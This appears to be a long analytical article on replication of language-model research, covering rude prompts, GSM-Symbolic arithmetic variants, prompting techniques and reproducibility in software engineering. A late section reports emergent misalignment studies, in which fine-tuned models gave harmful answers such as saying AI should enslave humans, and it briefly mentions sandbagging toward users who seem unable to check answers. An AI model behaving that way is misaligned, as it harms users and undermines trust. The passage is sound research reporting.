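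The narrow claim that rudeness helped GPT-4o on the original 50 questions is harder to judge. The February rerun did not reproduce it, which counts against any lasting effect. But the original runs agreed so closely that run noise alone is unlikely to explain the 2025 result. The snapshot OpenAI was serving at the time may really have answered two more questions correctly when insulted, but nobody can check this without the snapshot's name.

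Dobariya and Kumar called their 2025 experiments preliminary, warned that 50 questions might limit how far the findings generalise, and asked for replications on other models. They also suggested that more advanced models might ignore tone. They then ran such a replication themselves and published a result that undercuts their main finding. But they did not list their use of runs as the sample among the limitations, and in their ethics section they described the result as something that "LLMs" do.

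The original finding has lasted better in the press. A November 2026 Fortune article by Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, opens with the 2025 result. It also mentions the small sample and the reliance on GPT-4o, and adds that most users no longer have access to that model.

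## Does testing many models make a finding safe?

The claim about rude prompts began with one model and 50 questions. Testing many models makes it unlikely that a quirk of one product explains the result, but it doesn't protect against flaws in questions that all the models share. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models from five companies on reworked school arithmetic problems and concluded that language models do not truly reason. Other researchers have since re-analysed the scores and repeated parts of the experiment, and most of their objections concern the problems.

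### One hundred problems in fifty versions

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random and turned each into a template. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, including 31 building blocks, eight stuffed animals and nine stacking rings, and the model has to work out how many are bouncy balls, which make up the rest. The template keeps the sentences but draws a new name and new numbers for each version. Fifty versions of each problem gave 50 test sets, each with one version of every problem. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models reasoned step by step. Nearly all the models used deterministic decoding.

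Another dataset, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause says that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
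|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |

New names and numbers lowered the scores of 22 of the 25 models, usually by a few points. The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, by over 65 points for one small model, Phi-3-mini.

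Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that models lack genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. They cited the drops above, the spread of scores across the 50 sets, and further drops when they made the problems longer.

Their scores do not establish this, even if every drop is real. The paper suggests that some original problems may have leaked into the models' training data. A leak would inflate scores on the originals but would not cast doubt on scores on the variants. Gemma 2 27B solved 88.3% of problems with newly drawn numbers, whose answers it could not simply have memorised.

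### How much of the spread is chance?

Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied at all, since the reasoning steps were the same in every set.

Chance would produce a gap of that size. If a model has an independent 82% chance of solving each problem, its highest and lowest scores on 50 sets of 100 problems will be about 17 points apart on average. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, make the same point with confidence intervals. Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores on the 50 sets ranged from about 69% to 81%, all inside the 95% interval around its score on the original problems.

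Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this calculation assumes what is in dispute, because it treats a model's failures as random. They argued that someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called. Their example is a pupil who can solve every primary-school problem but no secondary-school ones, and so would always score exactly 50% on a test with ten of each.

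This is a fair point about consistency, which differs from average accuracy. Under deterministic decoding, a model that solves a problem about Oliver and fails the same problem about Liam is not robust. But perfect consistency over 51 versions (the original and its 50 variants) is a strict standard. Even a solver who was right 99% of the time would meet it on only 60% of problems. In a later rerun, Gemma 2 27B Instruct got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 problems, while Gemma 7B did so for only ten.

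The spread also widened when the researchers added clauses that made the problems longer, which they took as a sign that matching patterns had become harder for the models. Ivanova and colleagues call the widening a trivial consequence of lower accuracy, because the variance p(1 − p) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. Lower accuracy explains much of the widening, but not all of it. With two clauses added, Phi-3.5-mini scored 44.8% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, but the true standard deviation of a score on 100 independent answers cannot exceed 5.0 points. Either those sets contained fewer than 100 problems or the errors within a set were related.

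### Did the new numbers lower accuracy?

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop with a one-sample t-test, which compares a model's average score on the 50 sets with its original score. The drop was significant in nearly every model. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.5 points, so the drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors.

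The test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from a single set of 100 problems. Generating more sets would lower the p-value without adding any original problems, as with the runs in the first study of rude prompts.

Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better and 21 showed no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, and add that extensive statistical testing contributes little to the main point of their paper.

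Ivanova and colleagues did not have results for individual problems, so their Fisher's test had to treat the originals and the variants as separate samples, which loses the advantage of a paired comparison. For a model with about 50% accuracy, the test would have 80% power only if accuracy dropped by around 14 points.

Two of the four significant differences also appear to come from an error in the published table. The table lists seven models in both a base version and an instruct version, which has had further training to follow instructions. In five of the seven pairs, both versions have exactly the same average score on the variants and the same standard deviation to two decimal places. Different models are very unlikely to match so closely five times, so the instruct results were probably copied into the base rows.

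For Gemma 7B, the table therefore seems to compare the base model's 50% on the originals with the instruct model's 25.6% on the variants. For Llama 3 8B, it compares 61% with 74.6%, which produced the only significant improvement. When another team ran the base models in 2026, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, while Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

The published scores allow a better test than either of these. If the originals are no easier than the variants, a model's score on the original set should look like its score on a 51st set from the same templates. The typical distance between the score on one new set and the average score on 50 others is the standard deviation times √(1 + 1/50). For Phi-3.5-mini that is 3.4 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is 1.7 times the typical distance, with a p-value of about 0.09. The drop is significant in six of the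 20 models that remain after excluding the five base models with doubtful scores. Two of the six, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

### From 25 models to seven

Testing each model separately ignores that 22 of the 25 moved in the same direction. If the models were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0002.

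But the models are not independent. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a base model and its instruct version are closely related, and that different sizes and minor updates of one model probably are too. They reduced the 25 to seven less related models by taking the newest and largest instruct version from each family, and built a second set of seven from the smallest versions.

They compared the scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the seven changes by size and checks whether the rises and falls are balanced. If the variants make no difference, each model is equally likely to rise or fall, so there are 2⁷, or 128, equally likely patterns of rises and falls. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 for the largest models and 0.078 for the smallest. The first is 6/128, which occurs when six models fall and the one that rises has the second-smallest change.

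Ivanova and colleagues call this some, albeit weak, evidence of a decline. It is weak partly because the method cannot produce a p-value below 2/128, or 0.016, with only seven models, even if all of them get worse. The irrelevant clause gave exactly that value in both sets of seven. Its effect was also significant in every model tested separately, so the critics and the original researchers agree on this result.

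Counting the 25 models as seven may be too strict, since related models are not exact copies. The true strength of the evidence lies between 0.0002 and 0.047. How many independent models the 25 are equivalent to is a separate question.

Choosing less related models also doesn't fix a larger weakness, which is that all of them answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems have smaller numbers than the variants, or are in every model's training data, even unrelated models will all do worse on the variants. Testing more models would confirm the decline but not show its cause.

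### Clark's fallacy and the mixed model

Psychologists had this problem too, and in 1973 Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and tests 20 of each on a group of volunteers. If the analysis accounts only for differences between volunteers, testing enough of them will make almost any difference between the two sets of words statistically significant, even if two or three odd verbs cause all of it. The result supports a claim only about those 40 words, not about nouns and verbs in general.

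The error is to analyse the words as a fixed set but then generalise from them as if they were a sample. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the problems correspond to the words, and the models and generated sets correspond to the volunteers.

A mixed model avoids much of this. It is a statistical model that combines fixed effects, which the researcher wants to measure, with random effects, which describe how the sampled things differ from one another. The team that reran the experiment in 2026 fitted one to each language model:

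log(odds of a correct answer) = a + b × variant + u

The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a version with new numbers, so b measures the effect of changing the numbers. Each template has its own random effect u, which measures how much easier or harder than average it is. The model assumes the values of u follow a bell curve.

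The effect is on the odds of a correct answer, so the change in percentage points depends on the language model's starting accuracy on each template. Suppose new numbers halve the odds. If the model starts at 80%, the odds fall from 4 to 2 and accuracy falls to 67%. If it starts at 99%, accuracy falls only to 98%.

All versions of a template share u, so the analysis compares each original with its own variants. It also treats 50 variants of a template as one cluster, not as 50 independent problems, and the design effect measures this same clustering.

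The mixed model only partly solves Clark's problem. It gives each template its own difficulty but assumes that new numbers change the odds equally on all of them. If new numbers greatly reduce accuracy on some templates and not at all on others, the p-values will be too small for a claim about new templates.

### Twenty models run again

The 2026 team ran 20 of the original 25 models, all open and with at most 27 billion parameters. Its results on the variants were within about eight points of the published ones, apart from those for the base models with doubtful scores. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. The team's appendix also gives p-values after Holm's correction for 20 tests.

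| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 |
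| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 |

After correction, only Phi-2 remains. By the usual standard, the team's headline figure of eight therefore overstates the support for the original claim, and the team argues that even eight is strikingly few.

However, counting the models with significant results is a poor summary. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by 5.3 points on average. The p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for a typical model. With that much noise, a true drop of 5.3 points in every model would be significant in only about a third of them, or about seven of the 20, which is close to the eight observed.

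With 100 original problems, the rerun could reliably detect only drops of about ten points or more, so the 12 other results are not evidence that those models are unaffected. But Phi-2's 20-point drop is too far from the average to be chance, so the size of the effect does vary between models.

### Larger numbers

The variants may also be harder than the originals. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the problem about toys, which *GSM-Symbolic* prints as its example template. The original problem has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. The template draws totals between 100 and 500, and its answers lie between 85 and 200, so it cannot generate the original problem.

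To see whether this matters, they gave two models simple additions and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers grew. They then estimated how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not much smaller than the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. Because this is one template out of 100, it shows only that larger numbers could explain part of the drop.

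Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that the numbers stay within a range that models handle well. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for a little over a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop.

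The 2026 team compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and confirmed that those in the variants are larger. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants. When the team added number size to its mixed model, four of the eight language models with a significant drop no longer had one.

The team says that the larger numbers account for significance in half of the cases. This is literally true, but a p-value can cross 0.05 even when the estimate has hardly changed. The table shows the odds ratio, which is the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving an original, so 1 means no effect.

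| Model | Odds ratio before | Odds ratio after allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Number size explains about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini (measured in log odds) and two-fifths in Mistral. In the two Gemma models, it explains only about a fifth. In Gemma 2 9B, where the drop stayed significant before correction, it explains none of the effect.

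*MathRobust-LV* (2025) avoided this problem by changing the names, contexts and variables in secondary-school questions but keeping the numbers and answers. It tested 34 models, and accuracy still fell by 9% to 11% in smaller models and by less in stronger ones. Larger numbers therefore cannot be the only reason small models do worse on altered questions. But rewriting the context is a bigger change than swapping names, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that new names alone lowered accuracy much less than new numbers did.

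### Other prompts and other explanations

All the results so far, including those from the 25 models, come from one prompt format. The 2026 team also tested the eight affected models with four other formats. Two used worked examples with a plainer layout, and one of these listed the known quantities first. The other two asked for a short Python program, so the computer did the arithmetic.

| Prompt format | Average change from originals to variants | Models with a significant drop |
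|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 points | 8 |
| Plainer layout | −4.0 points | 2 |
| Plainer layout, quantities listed | −3.2 points | 1 |
| Python | +0.4 points | 1 |
| Python, quantities listed | −1.3 points | 0 |

The drop almost disappears when the model writes a program. The model still has to work out which calculations to do, so this suggests that arithmetic mistakes caused much of the drop, which would weaken a claim about reasoning.

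However, the team chose these eight models because their drops were significant under the original prompt. Results selected for significance are too large on average, so the drops were likely to shrink somewhat under any new format. A fairer test would have run all 20 models with every prompt.

The team also proposes a different explanation for each model's failures. Phi-2 seems to struggle with arithmetic, since its drop persisted in both written formats and vanished in both Python ones. Gemma 2B lost ten points in the plainer layout but none when the worked examples listed the quantities, so it may fail to match numbers to the right objects. The team's only explanation for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral is that they repeat patterns from their training data. Llama 3 8B often left the answer blank in the plainer layouts, and its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% in one and 16% in the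 other. It may have been unable to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem.

These are hypotheses, as the team acknowledges, and the evidence for them is thin. Each depends on which of five comparisons happened to be significant in a single model, and every comparison used 100 original problems. Phi-2's pattern is the most convincing, because it dropped by 20 and 17 points in two of the written formats. The evidence that Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral fail for a different reason than the others is much weaker. The re-analysis criticises blanket statements about language models, but it also draws several conclusions from single-model results.

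### When is a clause irrelevant?

The irrelevant clause had the largest effect, and none of the statistical objections overturned this finding. The finding's weak point is the answer key, which is correct only if the clause really is irrelevant.

Some of the published examples have a clear right answer. In one, small kiwis still count as kiwis. In another, Liam has to pay today's prices, but the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off and got the wrong total. The right answer is less clear in a third example, where a customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer key ignores the donation and gives $60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39, which is probably wrong, but a reader might well wonder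 why the question makes the donation a condition.

In March 2026, another group tested how much such ambiguity matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released GSM-NoOp, so the group had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses in the style of the published examples. This gave 945 usable problems. The group tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and found a drop very similar to the original.

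They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It approved only 117 of the 945, or 12.4%. One approved clause described a discount on orders larger than the one in the problem. In a rejected clause, three of a basketball player's shots turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which would change the player's total. On the 117 approved problems, accuracy fell by zero to two percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

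GPT-4o is the most informative of the three models because the original study also tested it, and it lost 32 points there. The use of newer models can't be why its drop disappeared, so the reason must be the choice of clauses.

The rerun rules out a drop close to 32 points on the approved clauses, but not a small drop. If adding the clause changed the result on one problem in 20, the 95% interval with 117 problems would be about ±4 points, and somewhat wider after allowing for repeated templates. A true loss of five points could easily go undetected.

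The filter may also have made the test too easy. If one language model confidently judges a clause irrelevant, other models can probably ignore it easily, so the filter could have removed the problems that expose the weakness along with the ambiguous ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge instead, it approved 36% of the clauses, and agreement between the two judges was only 0.32 after correction for chance. The drops were indistinguishable from zero under either judge, which is reassuring, but Opus had also written the clauses and was one of the models under test. The new clauses may also differ from the unreleased originals, so the rerun cannot show how many of the originals were ambiguous.

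Other experiments suggest that irrelevant information does sometimes mislead models. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues generate arithmetic problems from a diagram of which quantities depend on which. This lets them add information that cannot affect the answer, so nobody has to judge its relevance. The models they tested were sensitive to it, and made mistakes both in choosing the steps and in the arithmetic. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less accurate, and write longer reasoning, as the distracting text becomes more similar to the question.

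These results fit the rerun better than they may seem to, because a clause that closely resembles the useful information is both more distracting and more likely to be ambiguous. Giving people the same problems could help show whether distraction or ambiguity explains the errors. If careful people also subtract the donated loaves, the answer key is at fault, but if they ignore the clauses that mislead the models, the models have a real weakness.

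## Which published effects have held up when repeated, and which have not?

The advantage of rude prompts disappeared on new questions and new models, and the drops reported in *GSM-Symbolic* held up only in part. When researchers retested other published effects, some were too small to detect, and others appeared in several model families at very different strengths.

### Five prompting techniques on six models

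In 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues retested five published effects of adding text to a question. In four, the added text had reportedly improved models' answers. The fifth, sandbagging, is a tendency to give worse answers to users who seem unable to check them.

| Technique | Text added to the question | Change in accuracy, all models and items |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step" | 0 points (p = 0.80) |
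| ExpertPrompting | A description of the model as an expert | +1 point (p = 0.21) |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | −1 point for each (p = 0.20 and 0.27) |
| EmotionPrompt | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | +1 point (p = 0.74) |
| Re-reading | The question a second time | Significant gains in Llama 3 8B and 70B only |

The team ran the tests in June 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and the two Llama 3 models. They took 150 items from each of five datasets, which covered common sense, multi-step yes-or-no questions, arithmetic, school science and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They checked all 750 by hand because many published questions were faulty. In the common-sense dataset, 10.9% of questions had punctuation errors alone.

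Results for single datasets varied more. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, by 11.3 points. Its 8.7-point gain on common sense was not significant. With 30 combinations of model and dataset, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

Re-reading was the only technique with a clear benefit. The test statistics imply gains of roughly seven to eleven points in the two Llama models, though the paper's text does not give the sizes. The largest gain in the other four models was two points.

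Two of the failures to replicate are weak evidence against the original studies, which measured something else. ExpertPrompting had a language model compare the quality of answers, and it rated the expert version better 48.5% of the time. The sandbagging study used TruthfulQA, the dataset about popular misconceptions. A model could give an uneducated user worse answers about misconceptions and still do arithmetic equally well for everyone.

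### Could the replication have found the effects?

The replication by Vaugrante and colleagues could reliably detect only fairly large effects. For a model with 75% accuracy, the tests they appear to have used have 80% power only for changes of at least about 14 percentage points on one dataset, or six points across all 750 items. The original re-reading study reported an average gain of 2.7 points in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If re-reading improved GPT-3.5's accuracy by that much, the replication had less than a one-in-four chance of a significant result.

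Power was low partly because the tests seem to have been unpaired. The 11.3-point drop amounts to 17 of 150 items, and the reported chi-square value is 4.47. An ordinary unpaired test gives that value if correct answers fell from 120 to 103. McNemar's test, which is for paired data, cannot give 4.47 for a net loss of 17, however many answers changed.

A paired test could have changed some conclusions. The paper reports a p-value of 0.14 for the 8.7-point gain on common sense, which is consistent with a rise from 95 correct answers to 108. If 22 answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.03. The researchers could check this from their stored answers without running any model again.

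Some models also had little room to improve. Vaugrante and colleagues describe accuracy on the puzzles as near perfect and recommend harder questions for newer models.

The largest original claims still did not hold up. Vaugrante and colleagues say the study that introduced "Let's think step by step" reported an average improvement of about 36%. Even an unpaired test would have easily detected an effect near that size, so the technique clearly did not have one in these models under these conditions.

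### How EmotionPrompt's 115% became 2.58%

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced EmotionPrompt in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They tested 11 encouraging or worrying phrases on six models and reported a relative improvement of 115% on BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tasks. The scores below are averages over the six models, on a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert.

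| Who wrote the original prompt | No phrase | Average of 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 (+4.4%) | 11.92 (+17.3%) |
| A program | 2.39 | 5.20 (+117.6%) | 7.47 (+212.6%) |

The 115% is evidently the average of the two percentages in the last column. The same calculation gives the paper's other headline figure, 8.00% on a set of simpler tasks. Two choices make the BIG-Bench figure large. Li and colleagues used the best phrase, which they could identify only after seeing the scores, so the winner's curse applies. They also averaged percentages, one of which is huge because the starting score is close to zero. The gain behind that percentage was five points out of 100.

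Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the improvement as 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% over all the tasks. They attribute the difference from the original figures to using the average phrase instead of the best one, but that change alone leaves an improvement of 61% on BIG-Bench. The rest of the reduction comes from leaving out the prompts written by a program. Leaving them out is defensible, since few people would use prompts that score barely above guessing, but it reduces the improvement more than switching to the average phrase does.

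The replication also criticises Li and colleagues for testing models on "a total of 45 tasks", as if these were 45 questions. Each task is a dataset, usually of 100 questions, so the original study used about 4,000 questions, far more than the replication's 750. The weakness of the EmotionPrompt study was how its researchers summarised the results, not a small sample.

The original data also do not support the claim that every model improved consistently. On the simpler tasks, with prompts written by people and no worked examples, the phrases lowered accuracy on average in three of the six models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

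### Models that reason without being asked

A test of chain-of-thought prompting can find no effect because the model already reasons without being told to. Vaugrante and colleagues asked models to put their final answer after a marker, which left room for reasoning before it. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the chain-of-thought instruction and 931 with it, and its accuracy hardly changed.

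In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open models in three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, the prompt asked for the final answer alone. In the third, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16 tokens (word pieces), so it had no room to reason.

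The models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K problems even when asked for only the final answer. When the prompt did not say whether to show working, as in the 2024 replication, they wrote more than 16 tokens on every problem. Long answers do not always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues found a step towards the solution in 63% of the long answers written when the prompt gave no such instruction.

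The measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning can depend heavily on whether the model is asked or forced to give a short answer in the comparison condition. On 398 competition mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points compared with requested short answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how much it helps this model and both be right about their own comparison. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that the team reviewed had constrained the direct answer.

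The original chain-of-thought effect may therefore be real but not show up in an ordinary conversation with a newer model. This does not fully explain the 2024 result. Vaugrante and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 often did not reason unless prompted, yet it still showed no significant gain, possibly because of low statistical power.

### Later tests of re-reading and personas

Re-reading has done better in later work than the 2024 replication suggested. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested a similar technique, which repeats the whole prompt. A language model processes text in order, so it processes the start of a prompt without access to what follows. When it processes the second copy, it can use the entire prompt at every word.

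The team tested seven models from four companies, including GPT-4o, in ten settings each. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gains did not come from extra length.

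The gain from repetition depended heavily on the task. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Gains on multiple-choice questions were smaller when the question came before the options. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, repetition usually made no significant difference (22 ties, five gains and one loss), perhaps because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question.

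That pattern could explain why re-reading failed on four models in 2024, when all the models were free to reason. But it doesn't explain why the two Llama models improved, and Leviathan and colleagues did not test any Llama model.

*ReasonLab* (2026) compared several techniques on multiple-choice questions and found no benefit from repeating the prompt. Five other techniques, including chain-of-thought and a short description of a role for the model to play, raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points over direct prompting, with no clear differences between them. The paper suggests that all five work by getting the model to write out its reasoning. The gains disappeared in models trained to reason by default.

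This could also explain the conflicting results for personas. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) summarises one study in which role-play raised accuracy on algebra questions from 53.5% to 63.8%. It also lists two in which an expert persona made no difference, one on very hard science questions and one on 2,410 questions from MMLU. A persona may help only when it prompts the model to reason and reasoning helps with the question. None of these studies varied the persona and the amount of reasoning separately, which would test this directly.

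Neither personas nor chain-of-thought prompting is reliable outside question answering. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested both on finding psychological themes, such as gratitude, in written text, and neither ever did significantly better than the basic prompt.

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeated part of an earlier programming study. The table compares GPT-4o's success rate on the same 195 tasks.

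| Prompt | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| Two examples added | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The three prompts ranked in the same order in the replication, but every score fell by at least five points, and the benefit of examples shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. The cause of the overall drop is unknown. OpenAI may have served a different snapshot of the model, and the replication also limited the length of answers.

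Rudyk and colleagues tested six models and conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently from older to newer models in each family, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more, a difference of six tasks out of 195. If adding examples changed the result on a tenth of the tasks for each model, that difference would be about one standard error. The paper gives no significance tests for such comparisons.

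### Rerunning software engineering studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, first released in October 2025, reports each stage of attempts to rerun studies from two leading 2024 conferences.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Papers examined | 85 |
| Used OpenAI models | 69 |
| Materials looked complete | 18 |
| Code and data were usable | 5 |
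| Results matched fully | 0 |
| Results matched partly | 2 |

Most of the 85 papers were excluded before anyone could test their findings. Thirty-five came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to recover. Other common problems were missing scripts, unspecified software versions and models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

The researchers repeated most experiments 30 times and counted a published number as reproduced if it fell within the range covering 95% of the new results. The largest failure was in a study of code translation, which had reported success on 79.9% of translations from Python. The reruns gave 45.6% to 55.3%. In a second study, a method for improving code summaries did worse in the reruns than the basic prompt for two of three programming languages. In a third, on generating search patterns, only five of 26 numbers matched.

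These failures do not show that the original numbers were wrong. The code translation paper named its model only as GPT-4, so the replication team had to guess which snapshot to use. For the study on search patterns, the team ran a later snapshot of GPT-3.5 than the one the paper specified.

The matching rule also favours noisy results. In a study on detecting security flaws, one precision score ranged from 50% to 82% between runs, so the published 75.2% counted as a match. In a study of computer logs, where the scores barely varied, a published 0.857 did not match because the lowest new result was 0.862. A reader would probably still trust the 0.857 more than the 75.2%.

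### Findings that spread to other models

Emergent misalignment, which comes from training rather than prompt wording, has been reproduced more widely than any of the prompting effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class.

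The researchers tested other models themselves, and the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 added GPT-4.1. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports instead of code, and found the effect in the open model families Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The rates below are approximate.

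| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Insecure code | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Insecure code | 5% |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models | Bad advice | Up to 40% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Bad advice | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Bad advice | 9% |

The claim that narrow training can cause broad misalignment is now well supported, because the effect appeared in models from several companies and with several kinds of training data. But the rate ranges from almost none to about half, so the original 20% is not a good prediction for a new model.

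Both teams measured these rates on the same eight questions, which the first team selected, and both used a language model to judge the answers. The replication therefore tested new models and training data but not new questions. The rates could be quite different on a random sample of the questions people ask.

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) report a smaller example of a finding that spread. They gave models a few rows of invented data, each with ten input numbers and a result, and asked them to predict the result for new inputs. They then made changes that should not matter, such as renaming the variables or reversing the order of the rows. The table shows how much the average prediction error changed, in either direction, when the prompt contained ten example rows.

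| Change | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| New variable names | 82.1% | 2.8% |
| Rows in reverse order | 69.2% | 9.7% |
| Variables in a new order | 1.4% | 5.3% |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama are both sensitive to changes that would not affect ordinary statistical software, such as renaming or reordering the variables. Llama gave identical predictions when the researchers repeated a prompt, so random variation between runs cannot explain its results. But the effects differed in size between the two models. Renaming the variables had about 29 times as much effect on GPT-4o-mini as on Llama, while reordering them affected Llama more.

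The 82% figure in the paper's abstract is the largest of 40 results for GPT-4o-mini and comes from using ten example rows. The same change moved the error by 39.7% with 20 rows and by 5.8% with 500. The team used only one generated dataset for the two language models, so the largest figures may depend partly on which ten rows the prompt contained. Reversing those rows raised GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.87 to 1.48, almost as bad as predicting the average every time (1.59).

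### Is there a replication rate for the field?

No published study gives a representative replication rate for research on language models. The cases above can't be used to estimate one, because researchers chose them for particular reasons. Vaugrante and colleagues picked well-known prompting techniques and expected the claims to fail. The software engineering study covered only papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Researchers followed up on emergent misalignment because it was alarming, and a team that found no effect in another model might not have published.

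The samples are also too small to estimate a replication rate precisely. Even if the five rerun software studies were a random sample, finding no full matches would be compatible with a true full-match rate as high as 52%.

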